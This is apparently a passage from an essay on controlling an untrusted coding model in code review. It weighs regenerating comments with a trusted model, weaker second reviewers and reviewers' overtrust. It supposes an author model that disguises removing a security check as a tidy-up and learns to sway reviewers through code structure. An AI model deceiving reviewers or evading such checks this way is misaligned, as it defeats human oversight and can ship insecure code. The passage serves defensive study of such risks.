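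These are older models, as a team's trusted model may be. Better tools also help. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Their system reports a finding only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

*P*(correct) × time saved > time to check + *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

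Suppose every finding takes 10 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 20, and a correct finding saves an hour. The average finding then saves 10 minutes if half of the findings are correct, but wastes about 17 if only one in six is.

When OpenAI used its code review system internally, authors changed their code in response to 53% of the system's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of the issues that people had already confirmed, the system found a larger share in human-written code than in model-written code. The system uses the same underlying model as the agent whose code it reviews, so it isn't a trusted model in the sense used here. A weaker model would probably do worse.

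The author model's wording can also mislead a second reviewer that is a model. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tests this by adding comments such as "correct code", adding false descriptions of the task, or changing variable names, without changing what the code does. A team could run the same test on its trusted model, or have that model review the blind version of the code.

The timing of the second review matters too. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted problems. Some began with a review written by ChatGPT, and others started without one. Those given the ChatGPT review kept 89% of the points in it and concentrated on the lines it mentioned, but they didn't save time, and the median share of planted problems found was 50% in both groups. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated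 review after the reviewer has finished their own inspection.

The trusted model may do better if it has evidence beyond the code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) studies weak models that review the work of strong coding agents. It keeps the reviewer the same but varies the evidence the reviewer gets, such as a generated test. Running a test seems more promising than relying on a weak model's judgment, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model understands the code.

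A second review is a better first step than regeneration for most teams, if they can tolerate the false alarms. It still exposes the reviewer to the author model's wording, so a team worried about deception may want both.

### Too much trust in the rewritten text

A reviewer who is suspicious of the author model may relax when a trusted model writes the comments and identifiers. They could easily mistake "trusted" for "accurate".

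The experiment by Khojah and colleagues shows that labels can affect reading without improving it. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as generated by a language model. Reviewers looked at those passages for longer, by as much as 60% for one complex passage. Their eye movements were no more detailed, though many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. A "trusted" label might instead lead people to spend less time on the code, but this experiment didn't test one.

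*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments in which people relied more on an AI's advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right. Reviewers may not notice this. In the study by Gao and colleagues, participants who saw an AI recommendation without reasons often followed it but never mentioned agreeing with the AI when they explained their decisions.

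When Newman and colleagues asked users of AI review about their reviews, 46% said they worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made those reviews insufficient. Respondents reported useful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but not for this one.

One possible remedy is to make people engage with a task before they see the AI's answer. In earlier experiments, this reduced overreliance but required more effort. A review tool could hide the regenerated docstring until the reviewer has written a sentence about what the function does. This wouldn't work for names, which the reviewer has to read along with the code. A team could also put a few false docstrings into practice reviews and count how many its reviewers notice.

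Excessive trust would reduce *g*, because reviewers would stop looking for the flaws that regeneration is meant to expose. It could also increase *c* if they believed the trusted model's mistakes. Mistakes that the team merges can do damage later. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) describes two outdated comments in Mozilla's code that had caused new bugs.

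This objection is serious, but it applies to any measure that shows the reviewer a second model's account of the code. Deleting comments and using neutral names avoid it.

### An author model that adapts

If developers train the author model on the decisions of reviewers who see only regenerated comments and identifiers, the training will no longer reward persuasive comments, but it will still reward anything else that makes approval more likely. Over time, the model could learn to influence reviewers through the structure of the code, which regeneration doesn't change, rather than through its wording.

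Structure is harder to deal with because simplifying the logic means rewriting the code, which the trusted model may not be able to do.

The shift requires training, so this objection is weaker for a team that uses a finished model and doesn't send its review decisions back to the developer. Developers could reduce the risk by not using approval of code with regenerated comments and identifiers as a training reward. Trębacz and colleagues similarly recommend that automated review use separate systems for training a model and for checking its work in use.

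Teams could also limit the size and complexity of changes, and watch for the shift by regularly giving reviewers changes with known flaws. If reviewers caught fewer of these flaws over time while the wording stayed under control, the team would have reason to suspect the code's structure. These measures don't guarantee that regeneration would keep working against a model trained to defeat it, so its benefit may be largest when a team first adopts it.

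### Three cases

Suppose an online shop asks its author model to show 50 products on each page instead of 20. The pull request changes one number and one test. A reviewer can check it in a minute, and comments could do little to disguise it. With *q* at 2% and *L* at 1, the illustrative loss from regeneration would be about 33 times the gain. In a change this small, *g* and *c* would both be close to zero anyway, leaving only the work of running the procedure. Making sure that someone reads the change would do more good than rewriting its comments, so the shop should leave the text alone, show the reviewer the original request and run the tests.

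The case is different if the session function belongs to a bank's login service and the team recently caught the author model describing the removal of a security check as a tidy-up. The team might then set *q* at 30% and *L* at 10, which would make the gain 0.30 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.45 and the loss 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. Regeneration would still be worthwhile if *g* were only 0.03, so the answer doesn't depend much on the exact value of *g*, which nobody has measured.

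This team should use blind regeneration and mask the log messages and the pull request description. The reviewer would read the result next to the original task and write down any objections, such as the extra five minutes. They would see the second reviewer's findings only after that, and the author model's explanation last.

A regenerated docstring describes the checks that a function contains, so it gives the reviewer no hint that one is missing. According to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), AI coding assistants produce code that works but lacks security constraints unless someone asks for them. It also cites an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The team needs its own list of required checks, with a test for each. It should also ask whether a model it distrusts this much should write login code.

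In the last case, the author model has invented a faster way to find clashing bookings among millions, and the trusted model can't follow it. Blind regeneration would produce vague or false names and remove the only explanation of how the algorithm works. If *c* rose to 0.30 and *g* fell to 0.05, the threshold for *q* would be 37.5% even with *L* at 10. If the new names were so poor that *g* fell to zero, no value of *q* would justify regeneration.

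The team should keep the author model's explanation here and treat it as a set of claims to check. The trusted model can't explain the fast algorithm, but it can write a slow one that compares every pair of bookings. The team can then run both on small random examples:

```python
for _ in range(100_000):
    bookings = random_bookings()
    assert fast_clashes(bookings) == slow_clashes(bookings)
```

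A disagreement would show that one of the two versions is wrong. Agreement is good evidence that they are correct but not proof, because the fast version might fail only on inputs that the random examples never include. Both versions could also get the same rule wrong, such as whether a booking that ends at noon clashes with one that starts at noon. A person has to settle such questions from the requirements.

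For stronger assurance, the team could ask the author model for evidence that a machine can check. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* cites proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which an untrusted producer supplies a certificate with the program and an ordinary tool verifies it. Such certificates are hard to produce for most software. If the team can't get one and a hidden failure would do serious harm, it should use the slow version or a published algorithm that its reviewers can follow.
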